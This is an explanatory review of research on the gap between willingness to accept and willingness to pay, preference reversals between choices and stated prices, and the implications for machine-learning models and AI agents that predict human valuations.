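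The gap can also be large if money can't replace the item, a point that Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, credits to Michael Hanemann. If a shop sells a mug for $6, then, ignoring the trip to the shop, nobody should pay more than $6 for the same mug or need more than $6 to give one up. People can't buy a replacement for a drained marsh, so they might want enormous compensation for losing it even if they could pay only a little to save it.

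### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, looked for a gap using mugs, which are cheap and easy to replace, so that neither expense nor scarcity could explain it. They gave half of a class of 44 Cornell students mugs that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. At each of a series of prices, owners said whether they would sell and non-owners said whether they would buy. The researchers then carried out trades at the price where supply met demand.

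Where students sat determined who got a mug, so the owners should have liked mugs about as much as the others did, and about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds, students made only 20% of the expected trades. The median selling price was more than twice the median buying price, and the gap did not shrink over the rounds. The same students had just traded tokens with known cash values under nearly the same rules, and made 33 trades in three rounds, exactly the number expected.

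Later experiments replaced the market price with one drawn at random, as in the BDM procedure, or added "choosers", who didn't own a mug and picked between a mug and money at each price. The table gives the median values.

| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 students, random price | $5.75 | no such group | $2.25 |
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

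Sellers and choosers faced the same material choice between a mug and some money, so income effects can't explain why sellers wanted twice as much. In the second experiment, the choosers' median was close to the buyers', so the gap came mostly from reluctance to give up the mug rather than reluctance to spend. In the third, reluctance to spend seems to have mattered more, though each group had only about 39 students.

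### How large the gap usually is

*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) combined studies of many kinds of goods. The average ratio of willingness to accept (WTA) to willingness to pay (WTP) was 3.28, and 6.23 for environmental goods. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, for people with experience of valuing the item, and in studies with incentive-compatible procedures. It was also smaller in newer studies, and differences in their methods explained only part of this.

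*A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities* (Wang, Yan and Li, 2025) found a median ratio of selling price to buying price of 1.61 across 35 health care studies or subgroups. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 29.19, but the extremes deserve little weight. Both came from Nigerian studies of services that prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. In the study with the highest ratio, 97% of the 104 patients answered the buying question but fewer than 5% the selling question, so the average selling price came from about five people. Many patients may have found it offensive or absurd to name a price for going without the service.

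The ratio of selling price to buying price is typically between 1.5 and 3.5, and it depends heavily on the item and the method. An analyst who applied the average ratio for environmental goods to a mug would overcorrect badly.

### Is the gap a misunderstanding?

The first-price misconception, the belief that people trade at the price they state, would create a gap by itself. A seller who holds it asks for (*v* + *R*)/2 and a buyer who holds it bids *v*/2, so their prices differ by *R*/2, whatever the mug's value *v*. In the random-price experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, the highest price *R* was $9.50, so the gap would be $4.75 if everyone held the misconception. The actual gap between the average prices was $3.57, which the misconception alone would produce if about three quarters of the students held it.

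The token trades are evidence against this. A buyer with the misconception would refuse to pay $4.75 for any token worth less than $9.50, and a seller with it would refuse to take less than $4.75 for any token. If three quarters of the students had thought this way, only about four of the 14 expected trades at $4.75 would have taken place in the first token round, but 13 did. Cason and Plott's students priced a card of known value much less accurately, but they had to write down a number. These students answered yes or no at each listed price, which makes the rule harder to misread.

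Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that researchers had guarded against other possible misunderstandings in different and incomplete ways. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, they combined the usual precautions, including training in the procedure and anonymous answers, and found no gap for mugs. If owners ask for more only when they misunderstand the rules, the extra amount is an artifact of the elicitation procedure.

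Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out in a comment that the original study had also collected prices for lotteries, which showed a significant and persistent gap under the same procedures. Their new experiment reproduced both results, with no gap for mugs and a clear one for lotteries. It is hard to see why training would correct a misunderstanding of the rules for one item and not for the other. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that their claim concerned consumption goods such as mugs and candy bars, for which researchers could turn the gap on and off by changing the procedure. But a set of precautions that removes the gap may work for reasons other than better understanding. Anonymity, for instance, might stop owners worrying about looking like poor negotiators.

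Plott and Zeiler's mug result is also in doubt, because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tried to reproduce it and failed.

Bartling, Engl and Weber tested for confusion about the procedure more directly in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014). They checked whether each participant could correctly price an item of known cash value and work out the payoffs from their own choices. The gap remained among people who passed both checks. A later version, *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary*, concludes more carefully that the gap can arise without such confusion. Confusion may still widen the gap in experiments where it is common.

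The gap also appears in direct choices. In *The art of the deal* (2023), 64 people bought and sold lottery tickets at posted prices, so they had no bid to misunderstand. As buyers, they accepted 40% of the offers. If they had valued the tickets the same way as sellers, they would have sold about 60% of them, but they sold only 47%.

### Loss aversion, bargaining and caution

The most common explanation for the gap is loss aversion, the idea that losing something hurts more than gaining the same thing pleases. Suppose a loss counts *λ* times as much as an equal gain, and a mug gives as much pleasure as gaining $4. A seller loses the mug and gains money, so they should ask for $4 × *λ*. A buyer gains the mug and loses money, so they should pay $4/*λ*. With *λ* = 1.5, the selling price is $6 and the buying price is $2.67, a ratio of *λ*², or 2.25.

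In this simple version, a fixed *λ* gives the same ratio for every purchase. Charles-Cadogan proves more generally that a fixed *λ* cannot make the gap fade as the size of the transaction changes, and proposes a model in which *λ* moves toward 1 when a transaction becomes large, familiar or market-like. That would fit the smaller gaps that Tunçel and Hammitt found among experienced people, but the model is theoretical and has not yet been tested on new data.

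Bargaining habits are a simpler possible explanation for the gap. Sellers often gain by naming a high price and buyers by naming a low one, so they may do the same out of habit where it can't help them. Kahneman and colleagues reply that such a habit should have disrupted the token markets too. This reply is good but not decisive, because a token has its value printed on it, and people may haggle only over things whose worth is open to argument.

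The third explanation is caution. Someone may only be able to say that a mug is worth between $3 and $7 to them. To be sure of avoiding a bad trade, they will pay at most $3 and sell for at least $7. Ariely and colleagues used a similar range of acceptable prices to explain anchoring, but here the end of the range a person states depends on whether they are buying or selling. Caution also fits the review by Wang and colleagues, where treatments with uncertain outcomes had a median ratio of 3.55, compared with 1.53 for informal care. The groups of studies differed in many other ways, so this is only a hint.

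Lotteries offer another clue about whether sellers or buyers depart further from a standard, because they have an expected value, the average payout over many draws. In *Who's biased?*, a meta-analysis of lottery experiments, Yechiam and Ashby found that selling prices were closer to expected value than buying prices were. They consider this a challenge to loss aversion, the usual explanation for why sellers ask too much. Expected value isn't a ticket's true value, since a person who dislikes risk can reasonably price the ticket below it. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one for mugs, where sellers are far from the neutral choosers and buyers are close.

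### Two prices that barely correlate

Most experiments have some people buy and others sell, so they can't show whether a person who asks a high price would also pay a high price. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, had the same people do both, in four surveys of representative samples totalling 4,000 American adults. Each person used price lists to price each of two lottery tickets twice, once as a seller and once as a buyer. One ticket gave a 50% chance of winning about $10. The selling and buying questions were far apart in the survey, and they used the same range of prices so that a difference in range could not create a gap.

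The average selling price was 90% of a ticket's expected value, and the average buying price was 68%. But only 58% of people asked for more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy one, while 12% gave equal prices and 30% asked for less than they would pay. Some of that 30% comes from the steps in the price lists, and other ways of reading the lists reduce it to 15%.

More surprisingly, the two prices were either uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated. Careless answers could hide a real relationship, but Chapman and colleagues found that people answered fairly consistently within each role. Across their measures, including the two prices, people's answers to paired questions had correlations of 0.64 to 0.83. The correlation between selling and buying prices also stayed near zero after correcting for measurement error. People seem to have one fairly stable way of pricing a lottery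 as sellers and another as buyers.

Loss aversion does not easily explain the near-zero correlation between selling and buying prices. If people differed only in loss aversion (*λ*), those who asked for more would pay less, and the correlation would be strongly negative. If they differed in how much they valued money or the ticket, it would be positive. A correlation near zero would require the two effects to cancel almost exactly. People with a larger gap were also no more averse to gambles that could lose them money. Chapman and colleagues chose lotteries for this test so that both measures concerned money, since someone might hate losing mugs but not dollars. They think caution is one of the explanations that fit best, because being unsure what a ticket is worth is separate from being unsure how to weigh gains against losses.

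Chapman and colleagues' results may not apply to everyone. An earlier version of their paper, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, put the correlation between the two prices at 0.15 to 0.2 in published experiments with students. They also mention a German study by Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann that did find a link between loss aversion and the price gap for a physical object.

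### Converting one price into the other

Suppose a developer trains an AI model on the prices people ask when selling, and it learns to predict them perfectly. To use the model to buy things for the same people, the developer divides each prediction by the average ratio of selling price to buying price.

In a hypothetical example, Ana would sell a mug for $6 and pay $4 for one, while Ben would sell for $8 and pay $2. The average selling price is $7 and the average buying price is $3, so the developer divides each person's selling price by 7/3 to forecast their buying price. The forecasts are $2.57 for Ana and $3.43 for Ben. They average $3, which is correct, but they rank Ben above Ana. An agent with one mug to buy would therefore buy it for Ben, even though Ana would pay more.

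If selling and buying prices both follow a normal distribution and have correlation *r*, then of two people, the one with the higher selling price also has the higher buying price with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. This probability is 50% when *r* is zero and 56% when *r* is 0.2.

The converted prices can also be worse than knowing nothing about the individual. Suppose buying and selling prices vary equally in proportion to their averages, and *σ* is the standard deviation of buying prices. If the developer forecasts the average buying price for everyone, the typical error is *σ*. If they divide each selling price by the ratio of the averages, it is

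*σ*·√(2(1 − *r*))

With no correlation, this error is 41% larger than *σ*. The conversion helps only when the correlation is above 0.5, which is far higher than any of the correlations found for lotteries. At zero correlation, a more flexible linear formula would do no better than forecasting the average for everyone.

The model needs information about how people behave as buyers. Chapman and colleagues found that buying prices were closely related to how large a prize people required before they would give up a sure sum for a gamble, while selling prices were closely related to the sure sum people considered as good as a gamble. The two sets of answers had little relation to each other, so a developer who collected only one kind would miss much of how people differ in the other role.

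These calculations concern differences between people pricing the same item. A model trained on selling prices might still rank different items well for one person, since someone who asks more for a rare wine than for an average one would probably also pay more for the rare one. The evidence on correlation comes mainly from lotteries, so the correlation for mugs could be higher. Developers also can't assume that an AI will get the direction of the gap right, since the language models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) priced a mug lower when selling than when buying.

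### If people really do mind losing things

Much of the gap may be something the model should learn rather than remove. Kahneman and colleagues held that much of it reflects real preferences, which depend on what people already have. Their tokens support this reading, since people don't mind giving up a token that they can only exchange for cash.

Suppose an owner asks $7 for a mug they would have paid $3 to get, and a buyer offers the owner's AI agent $5. If the owner asked for $7 because they would miss the mug, an agent that had "corrected" the $7 to $4 would sell it and leave them worse off. If they asked for $7 out of a habit of haggling, the same sale might leave them better off. If they were being cautious, neither $7 nor $3 is what the mug is worth to them, and the agent should probably ask before selling.

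The same question arises in public policy, where more is at stake. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* warns that using the wrong price, as almost all current practice does, can seriously bias decisions. For example, a health insurer deciding whether to stop paying for a treatment could ask how much patients would pay to get it or how much they would accept to give it up. Wang and colleagues point out that asking only how much patients would pay could undervalue what existing patients lose.

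Bernheim and Rangel's method requires the analyst to decide first whether ownership is an irrelevant condition of the choice or part of what the person is choosing, so it does not settle the matter. An owner who sells a mug and a chooser who takes money instead of a mug both go home with cash and no mug, but their outcomes differ if the experience of losing a mug counts as part of the outcome. It seems plausible that it should count for someone who has used the mug every morning for ten years. It is harder to believe that a student who received one a few minutes earlier would suffer a further $4 of loss by selling it.

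A developer can avoid part of this problem by using buying prices for an agent that buys and selling prices for one that sells. The selling agent then accounts for any real dislike of losing things, and the buying agent doesn't apply that dislike to a mug the person has never owned. But the selling agent also reproduces any haggling or confusion in the selling prices, so it would still refuse $5 for mugs that their owners would gladly sell at that price.

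## Choices compared with stated values

A developer who trusts neither buying nor selling prices could train a model on choices instead. But people often choose one of two things and put a higher price on the other, so a model trained on choices may wrongly predict which one they would price higher, and a model trained on prices may wrongly predict which one they would choose.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

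Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give the example of a bet with a 94% chance of $4.75 and another with a 19% chance of $23.50. Both pay about $4.47 on average. Most people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. An AI agent that relied only on those prices would pick the riskier bet for them.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971. In a typical experiment, as O'Donoghue and colleagues describe it, people choose between two such bets and also say what each is worth to them. Choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher is far more common than the opposite, so carelessness alone is not an obvious explanation.

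The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit preference reversal, but in 1979 they reported that they had reproduced it. Plott later proposed that practice helps people discover their preferences, whereas researchers who study reversals have usually concluded that people construct their preferences while answering.

### The same choice alone and in a list

People sometimes choose differently in a price list than when they see the same question alone, so a price list may not avoid the problem, even though each row is just a choice. Brown and Healy (2018) and two other teams tested this by giving some people a single choice and others a list with that choice as one of its rows.

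Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that the difference was significant for a sure $3 against an 80% chance of $4, but not for a 50% chance of $3 against a 40% chance of $4. Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, also found more risk taking in lists, using a large sample.

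Freeman and colleagues suggest that the payment rule could be responsible. The experimenter pays out only one row, drawn at random, so the whole list is a gamble. Someone who violates the independence axiom, like the pessimist with the lottery ticket, may have good reason to answer a row differently in a list than on its own.

The format of the questions can reverse people's apparent attitude to risk. Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, compared choices presented in a list with the same choices shown one at a time. When the chance of winning was small, people took risks in the lists but avoided them in the separate choices. For example, a 5% chance of $20 pays $1 on average. Someone who follows this pattern might prefer that bet to a sure $1.20 in a list, but prefer a sure $0.80 to the bet when asked that question alone. A model would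 predict that this person buys lottery tickets if it were trained on the lists, but not if it were trained on the separate choices.

### How noise can reverse a majority

In the earlier example, random errors made choices and prices disagree, and people made more of these errors when stating prices than when choosing. A reversal can also occur when people make more errors in choosing than in stating prices.

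Suppose 60 people mildly prefer the riskier of two bets and 40 strongly prefer the safer one. Errors are about twice as large when people choose as when they state prices. Large errors often reverse a mild preference but rarely a strong one.

| Group | People | Price the safer bet higher | Choose the safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer the riskier bet | 60 | 6 | 15 |
| Strongly prefer the safer bet | 40 | 40 | 39 |
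| Total | 100 | 46 | 54 |

Every person in the table has one fixed preference and usually acts on it, yet a majority chooses the safer bet and a majority prices the riskier one higher. From the totals alone, an economist might wrongly conclude that the question had changed what people wanted.

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of totals are possible when preferences are stable, under different assumptions about errors. If choices and prices are equally noisy, the two totals should match, which is the prediction earlier researchers tested. If errors are symmetric (as likely to be too high as too low), the totals can differ by up to 50 percentage points. The totals in the table are possible even if everyone's errors are the same size, because the preferences in it are lopsided. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average, the majority must be on the same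 side in both tasks.

They applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments, nearly all of them on preference reversals, and to 424 newer ones from two studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, who had collected choices and valuations from the same people for a different purpose. In 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones, more people chose the safer option than gave it the higher valuation. The table gives the share of experiments that are statistically inconsistent with stable preferences under each set of assumptions.

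| Assumptions added to stable preferences | Earlier experiments | Newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and valuations are equally noisy | 56% | 56% |
| Errors and preferences are symmetric, and errors are unrelated to preferences | 20% | 12% |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Errors are symmetric | 3% | 0% |

If choices and valuations can have different amounts of noise, 80% to 90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences, even under the strictest of the remaining assumptions.

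This result is weaker than it may sound because the test rarely rejects stable preferences. With 100 people answering each question, about the average for the earlier experiments, the test rejects them only if more than about 58% of people choose the safer bet and fewer than about 42% price it higher. An experiment in which 90% chose the safer bet and 55% priced it higher would pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence for stable preferences, although the old test did count too many differences as evidence against them.

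### What the same people's answers add

The newer data allow stronger tests because they link each person's choices to their valuations. Suppose people value a lottery at $15 on average, and one person says it is worth $12. Some of the gap is probably error, so their true value is likely between $12 and $15. If they then choose between the lottery and a sure $12, they should take the lottery more often than not.

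People's choices often didn't match their stated valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues looked at 1,748 choices where the offer was close to the person's own valuation and below the group's average. People took the safer option 55% of the time, though stable preferences predict less than half. Where the offer was above the average, they took it 63% of the time, as predicted.

O'Donoghue and colleagues then divided the data into 84 groupings, each based on one valuation task, with an average of 815 people. They assumed that preferences and errors both follow normal distributions and estimated the average preference separately from choices and from valuations. The two estimates differed significantly in 77% of groupings under one estimation method and 82% under another.

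Overall, neither procedure consistently produced more caution. People were more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in 54% of groupings under one method and 48% under the other. The direction of the difference depended more on the type of problem. When people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, they tended to be more cautious in choices, but when the lottery had three outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in valuations. When both options were two-outcome lotteries, there was no consistent difference in caution.

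These rejections also depend on the assumptions, including that valuations are normally distributed. Valuations in the data were lopsided, with a typical answer $2.77 above its group's average, so they did not fit a normal distribution exactly. Some of the 80% may reflect this rather than a change in preferences. But the differences were several dollars in many groupings, so the lopsidedness is unlikely to explain all of them.

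People's choices and valuations were still related, with an estimated correlation between 0.31 and 0.42 in the middle half of groupings. The correlation between the underlying preferences should be higher, because errors lower the estimate. In the surveys by Chapman and colleagues, buying and selling prices for lotteries were almost uncorrelated. A developer therefore seems better placed to predict choices from valuations than buying prices from selling prices.

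If preferences are stable, the estimates also imply that choices are considerably noisier than valuations. This is a problem for treating choices as the standard for checking valuations.

### Errors that depend on the unit

All these tests assume that errors are as likely to go one way as the other. Shubatt and Yang argue that errors in valuations are biased, and that the bias depends on how hard it is to compare the item with the unit people use to value it.

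A 94% chance of $4.75 is almost the same as a sum of money, so people can price it easily. A 19% chance of $23.50 is harder to price because they have to weigh a large prize against a small chance. When people are unsure, their answers move toward the middle of the range of plausible prices. For the riskier bet, that range is zero to $23.50 and its middle is $11.75, far above what the bet is worth to most people. In *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) review models of this kind and point out that such biases may be the best response to an imprecise sense of value.

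If this explanation is right, the bias should reverse when people value the bets in a different unit. They can say what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet, instead of naming a price. The riskier bet is then easier to value, because a 19% chance of $23.50 is nearly the same as a 19% chance of $24.

Suppose a slightly cautious person gives the middle of the range a weight of 5% when the comparison is easy and 20% when it is hard. The table uses these invented weights to show how the explanation works.

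| | 94% chance of $4.75 | 19% chance of $23.50 |
|---|---|---|
| True value in money | $4.45 | $4.09 |
| Stated price | $4.35 | $5.62 |
| True value as a chance of $24 | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| Stated chance | 25.6% | 18.1% |

This person prefers the safer bet throughout. They put a higher price on the riskier bet, but when they state each bet's value as a chance of winning $24, they value the safer one more, which matches their choices.

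Shubatt and Yang found this pattern in an experiment with 151 people. Participants usually chose the safer bets but put higher prices on the riskier ones. When they stated each bet's value as a chance of winning $24 instead of a price, they favoured the safer ones again. Another 152 people chose between and valued delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. They usually chose the earlier payment but put a higher present value on the later one. This reversal disappeared when they answered in days of delay instead of dollars.

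People's reported uncertainty also fits Shubatt and Yang's explanation. When answering in money, people were 56% more uncertain about the riskier bets than the safer ones, but when answering in chances, they were 16% less uncertain. An older explanation also predicts that changing the unit will change the ranking. It holds that people give more weight to whatever resembles the response scale, so a question about money makes them think about the size of the prize. The reports of uncertainty favour Shubatt and Yang's explanation but don't rule out the older one.

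A further experiment strongly suggests that the errors are biased. *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026) compared four units of valuation by having 252 people value pairs of bets with equal average payouts. The table shows which bet most people valued more in two of the pairs.

| Unit of the answer | $30 at 2% or $3 at 20% | $30 at 18% or $27 at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars won with a 20% chance | $30 at 2% | $27 at 20% |
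| Dollars won with a 50% chance | $30 at 2% | $30 at 18% |
| Chance of winning $30 | $3 at 20% | $30 at 18% |
| Chance of winning $40 | $3 at 20% | $27 at 20% |

The rankings differ in each unit. Unequal noise could explain some of this, but not easily how often individuals contradicted themselves. Suppose someone ranks two bets correctly 60% of the time in one unit and 70% in another. If the errors are independent, the two rankings will disagree 46% of the time. This figure can't exceed 50% as long as the person is right at least half the time in each unit. But 73% of people ranked the pair in the middle column one way when they answered in dollars won with a 50% chance and the opposite way when they answered in chances of winning $40.

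Either these people had no stable preference between the bets, or the units biased their answers. Shubatt and Yang assume stable preferences and show that their model of biased errors reproduces the pattern. The experiment's results are consistent with that assumption but don't test it. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu offers a related explanation for the differences between single choices and lists, and also assumes stable preferences.

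Shubatt and Yang conclude that an individual valuation may be badly biased, but the difference between two can still be informative if both are equally hard to make. A model trained on prices might therefore compare two similar bets correctly even if it overstates the value of both. It would be less reliable when comparing a simple bet with a complicated one.

### When stated prices are steadier than choices

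Stated prices can also be more consistent than choices. In *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) offered 400 participants two macarons or, a week later, three. Some participants considered getting the two macarons immediately, and others in 51 weeks. Half of each group chose an option, and the other half stated their WTP for each.

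| When the two macarons would arrive | Chose three macarons | Stated a higher WTP for three |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 43% | 76% |
| In 51 weeks | 88% | 88% |

The WTP percentages leave out people who gave both options the same price, which could have exaggerated the difference between the two methods. To address this, Lee and colleagues let people choose "indifferent" in a second experiment on home cleaning and found a similar pattern. Across 22 studies, they found that WTP and selling prices were less sensitive than choices to timing, to whether the wording emphasised gains or losses, and to the presence of a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look better.

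Stated prices may be steadier than choices because a question about money reminds people what similar things cost. Three macarons cost more than two, for example, whenever they arrive. The reminder helps only if the options differ in something that affects market prices. A larger apartment usually rents for more, but architectural style makes little difference to rent, so stated prices should be no steadier than choices when apartments differ only in style.

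Steadier answers are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who would rather have two macarons today than three next week may still state a higher price for the three, because three cost more in a bakery. An AI model could predict that answer from bakery prices without any information about the person's appetite, and an agent that relied on the prediction would order the wrong box. But the person may also be choosing impatiently, and may be glad to have three next week. The experiment can't show whether the choice or the stated price is the better guide, because nobody knows which box each person would have been happier with.

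Stated prices can also shift with context. In the experiment by Mazar and colleagues, the announced prices strongly influenced students' bids for a mug. If a question about money prompts people to look for prices to compare, it may make them less sensitive to a delay but more sensitive to a graph of prices they are shown.

### What a predictor has to include

Disagreement between people's choices and the prices they state is weaker evidence against settled preferences than researchers long thought. However, the linked data still give some reason to doubt that people have settled preferences.

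Developers of preference predictors need to pay as much attention to people's errors as to their preferences. Suppose a model has the correct preferred bet for each of the 100 people in the earlier table and always predicts that they will favour it. It would be right about 94% of their prices but only 84% of their choices. A developer who saw the two scores might conclude that the model was better at capturing the preferences behind prices, although it has every preference right in both cases. Another model could beat 84% on a set of choices by learning what causes the errors, such as a tendency to pick the option on the left, without learning any more about what people want.

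The model also needs to allow for bias. If it treats the $5.62 that someone states for the riskier bet as an unbiased estimate, more data of the same kind will make it more confident in the wrong number. It would then wrongly predict that this person will choose the riskier bet. A model could avoid this mistake by estimating bias and noise separately for each procedure.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that if errors only have to average zero, stable preferences are compatible with any pair of totals, even 99% of people choosing the safer bet and 1% pricing it higher. A model that is free to adjust the errors can therefore fit any such result, so the developer needs independent evidence about them. Asking people the same question twice would show how much their answers vary, but not whether both answers are too high. Cards of known value could reveal that, if the errors carry over to other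 goods.

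## AI models trained on records of human choices

Most machine-learning models of choice use any pattern in records of past choices that predicts the next one, without estimating bias and noise separately for each procedure. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages among the things that such algorithms now predict better than classic economic models. Choices between gambles are useful for finding out what these patterns are, because many research teams have recorded such choices, from different people and in different ways.

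### Thirteen thousand pairs of gambles

Early datasets were too small for machine learning to work without help from psychology. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition to predict how often people would pick each of two gambles. Entrants were given data on 210 problems and had to predict the choices in 60 new ones. The only one of the 20 submitted models that used no theory of human behaviour came 16th. The winner gave a learning algorithm the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model that simulates people who compare average payoffs but also follow habits such as assuming the worst outcome.

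Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, addressed the shortage of data in two ways. They first trained a neural network on BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 made-up problems, before training it on human choices. They also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, which contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. When the network was trained on human choices for only 1% of the training problems, or about 100, pretraining on BEAST's predictions cut its mean squared error from 0.039 to 0.016. When it was trained on all the training problems, pretraining made almost no difference (0.00947 without it and 0.00945 with it).

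*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Joshua Peterson and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on the same dataset, a network without psychological assumptions predicted the choices better than every existing psychological theory. The network may have learned how people choose between gambles, or it may have learned how these particular workers answered this online task.

### Two networks that disagree

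Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested this by training networks on two datasets and having each network predict the other's data. One dataset was choices13k. The other came from a 2015 competition, for which students at two Israeli universities chose between gambles in a laboratory. Because the student dataset was small, they first trained its network on BEAST's predictions.

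The table gives the networks' typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting what percentage of people would choose a gamble, on problems that were not in the training data.

| Network | Error on students | Error on online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on students | 7 points | 17 points |
| Trained on online workers | 14 points | 11 points |
| Trained on students, with noise added | 12 points | 12 points |

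Both networks did much better on new problems from their own dataset than on the other dataset, so they had not just memorised their training problems. Simpler learning methods showed the same pattern. An ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed this gap, because those problems come from the same people and procedure as the training problems.

The two datasets share few problems, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare the students' and workers' choices directly. They had both networks predict choices for the same problems and looked for features that explained the disagreements. In a linear model, the prizes, probabilities and other basic features explained only 12% of the variation in the disagreements. Adding features from psychology and economics raised this to 58%. The most informative features measured how much better one gamble was than the other. When one gamble was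 clearly better, the network trained on online workers predicted a split closer to even.

The clearest cases are problems in which one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely to.

| Prize | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| $96 | 90% | 85% |
| $90 | 0% | 5% |
| $14 | 5% | 0% |
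| $12 | 5% | 10% |

Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, although the $90 prize may make B tempting. As with cards of known value, choosing B is therefore an error rather than a preference. In 95% of such problems, 84% to 100% of the students' choices were correct. For the online workers, the range was 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the workers' choices were noisier, so they added noise to the student network's predictions in two steps. The first step makes every prediction less extreme by multiplying its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 0.62. The second assumes that 27.6% of the workers guess. If the student network predicts that 95% of people will choose A, the first step lowers this to 86%. The second step lowers it to 76%, because only half of the guessers choose A. This correction closed more than half of the gap in squared error between the student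 network and the networks trained on the workers.

Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from the workers' choices, so the corrected network had some information about the dataset it was predicting. But two numbers can't hold much detail about 13,000 problems, so the large improvement they produced is good evidence that noise was a large part of the difference. The guessing figure is harder to interpret because the datasets record only what share of people chose each gamble. If 27.6% of workers guessed all the time, the data would look the same as if all workers guessed 27.6% of the time.

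It is also unclear why the workers were noisier. They differed from the students in background, setting and pay. Students received their full winnings from one randomly chosen trial, while workers received 75 cents plus a tenth of their winnings from one. Students also faced each problem 25 times, and workers 10 times. Thomas and colleagues don't assume that the laboratory data are better, and cite a study in which online workers passed an attention check more often than laboratory participants did.

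Whatever the cause, the network trained on the workers had learned about its data source as well as about gambles. People who infer preferences from such predictions commonly treat the log odds of a choice as the strength of the preference behind it. By that measure, a 76% share for gamble A implies a preference only 40% as strong as a 95% share does, even if the workers and the students want money equally. The ranking of the gambles is more reliable, since this kind of noise never changes which one the majority chooses.

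### New people and new lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on valuations in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They gathered data from 14 earlier papers, covering 44 groups of participants, or subject pools. The participants had stated their certainty equivalent for each lottery, the sure sum they considered as good as the lottery.

The researchers compared two economic models with two "black box" algorithms, which can fit almost any pattern and contain no economic theory. The economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight some probabilities and underweight others, and may treat losses differently from gains. One of the black boxes was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

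When the training and test data came from the same pool, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times that of the random forest. Andrews and colleagues then trained each model on one pool and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error of any of their models fitted directly to the new pool, so a score of 1 means that the transferred model did as well as the best of those. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often did well on new pools, but its worst scores were much higher than prospect theory's.

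The black boxes had trouble because the lotteries were new, not because the algorithms had learned the quirks of one group of people. Thirty of the pools came from a single study that had used almost the same lotteries in 30 countries, and among these pools the black boxes transferred about as well as the economic models.

An example in the paper shows why. Suppose the training data contain one lottery, a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. A new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. An expected utility model fitted to the first lottery predicts $10.80 for the new one, because it relates the value of any lottery to its prizes and probabilities. A decision tree trained on the same lottery predicts $3 again. More varied training data should help, and the black boxes did trail by less when trained on three pools instead of one.

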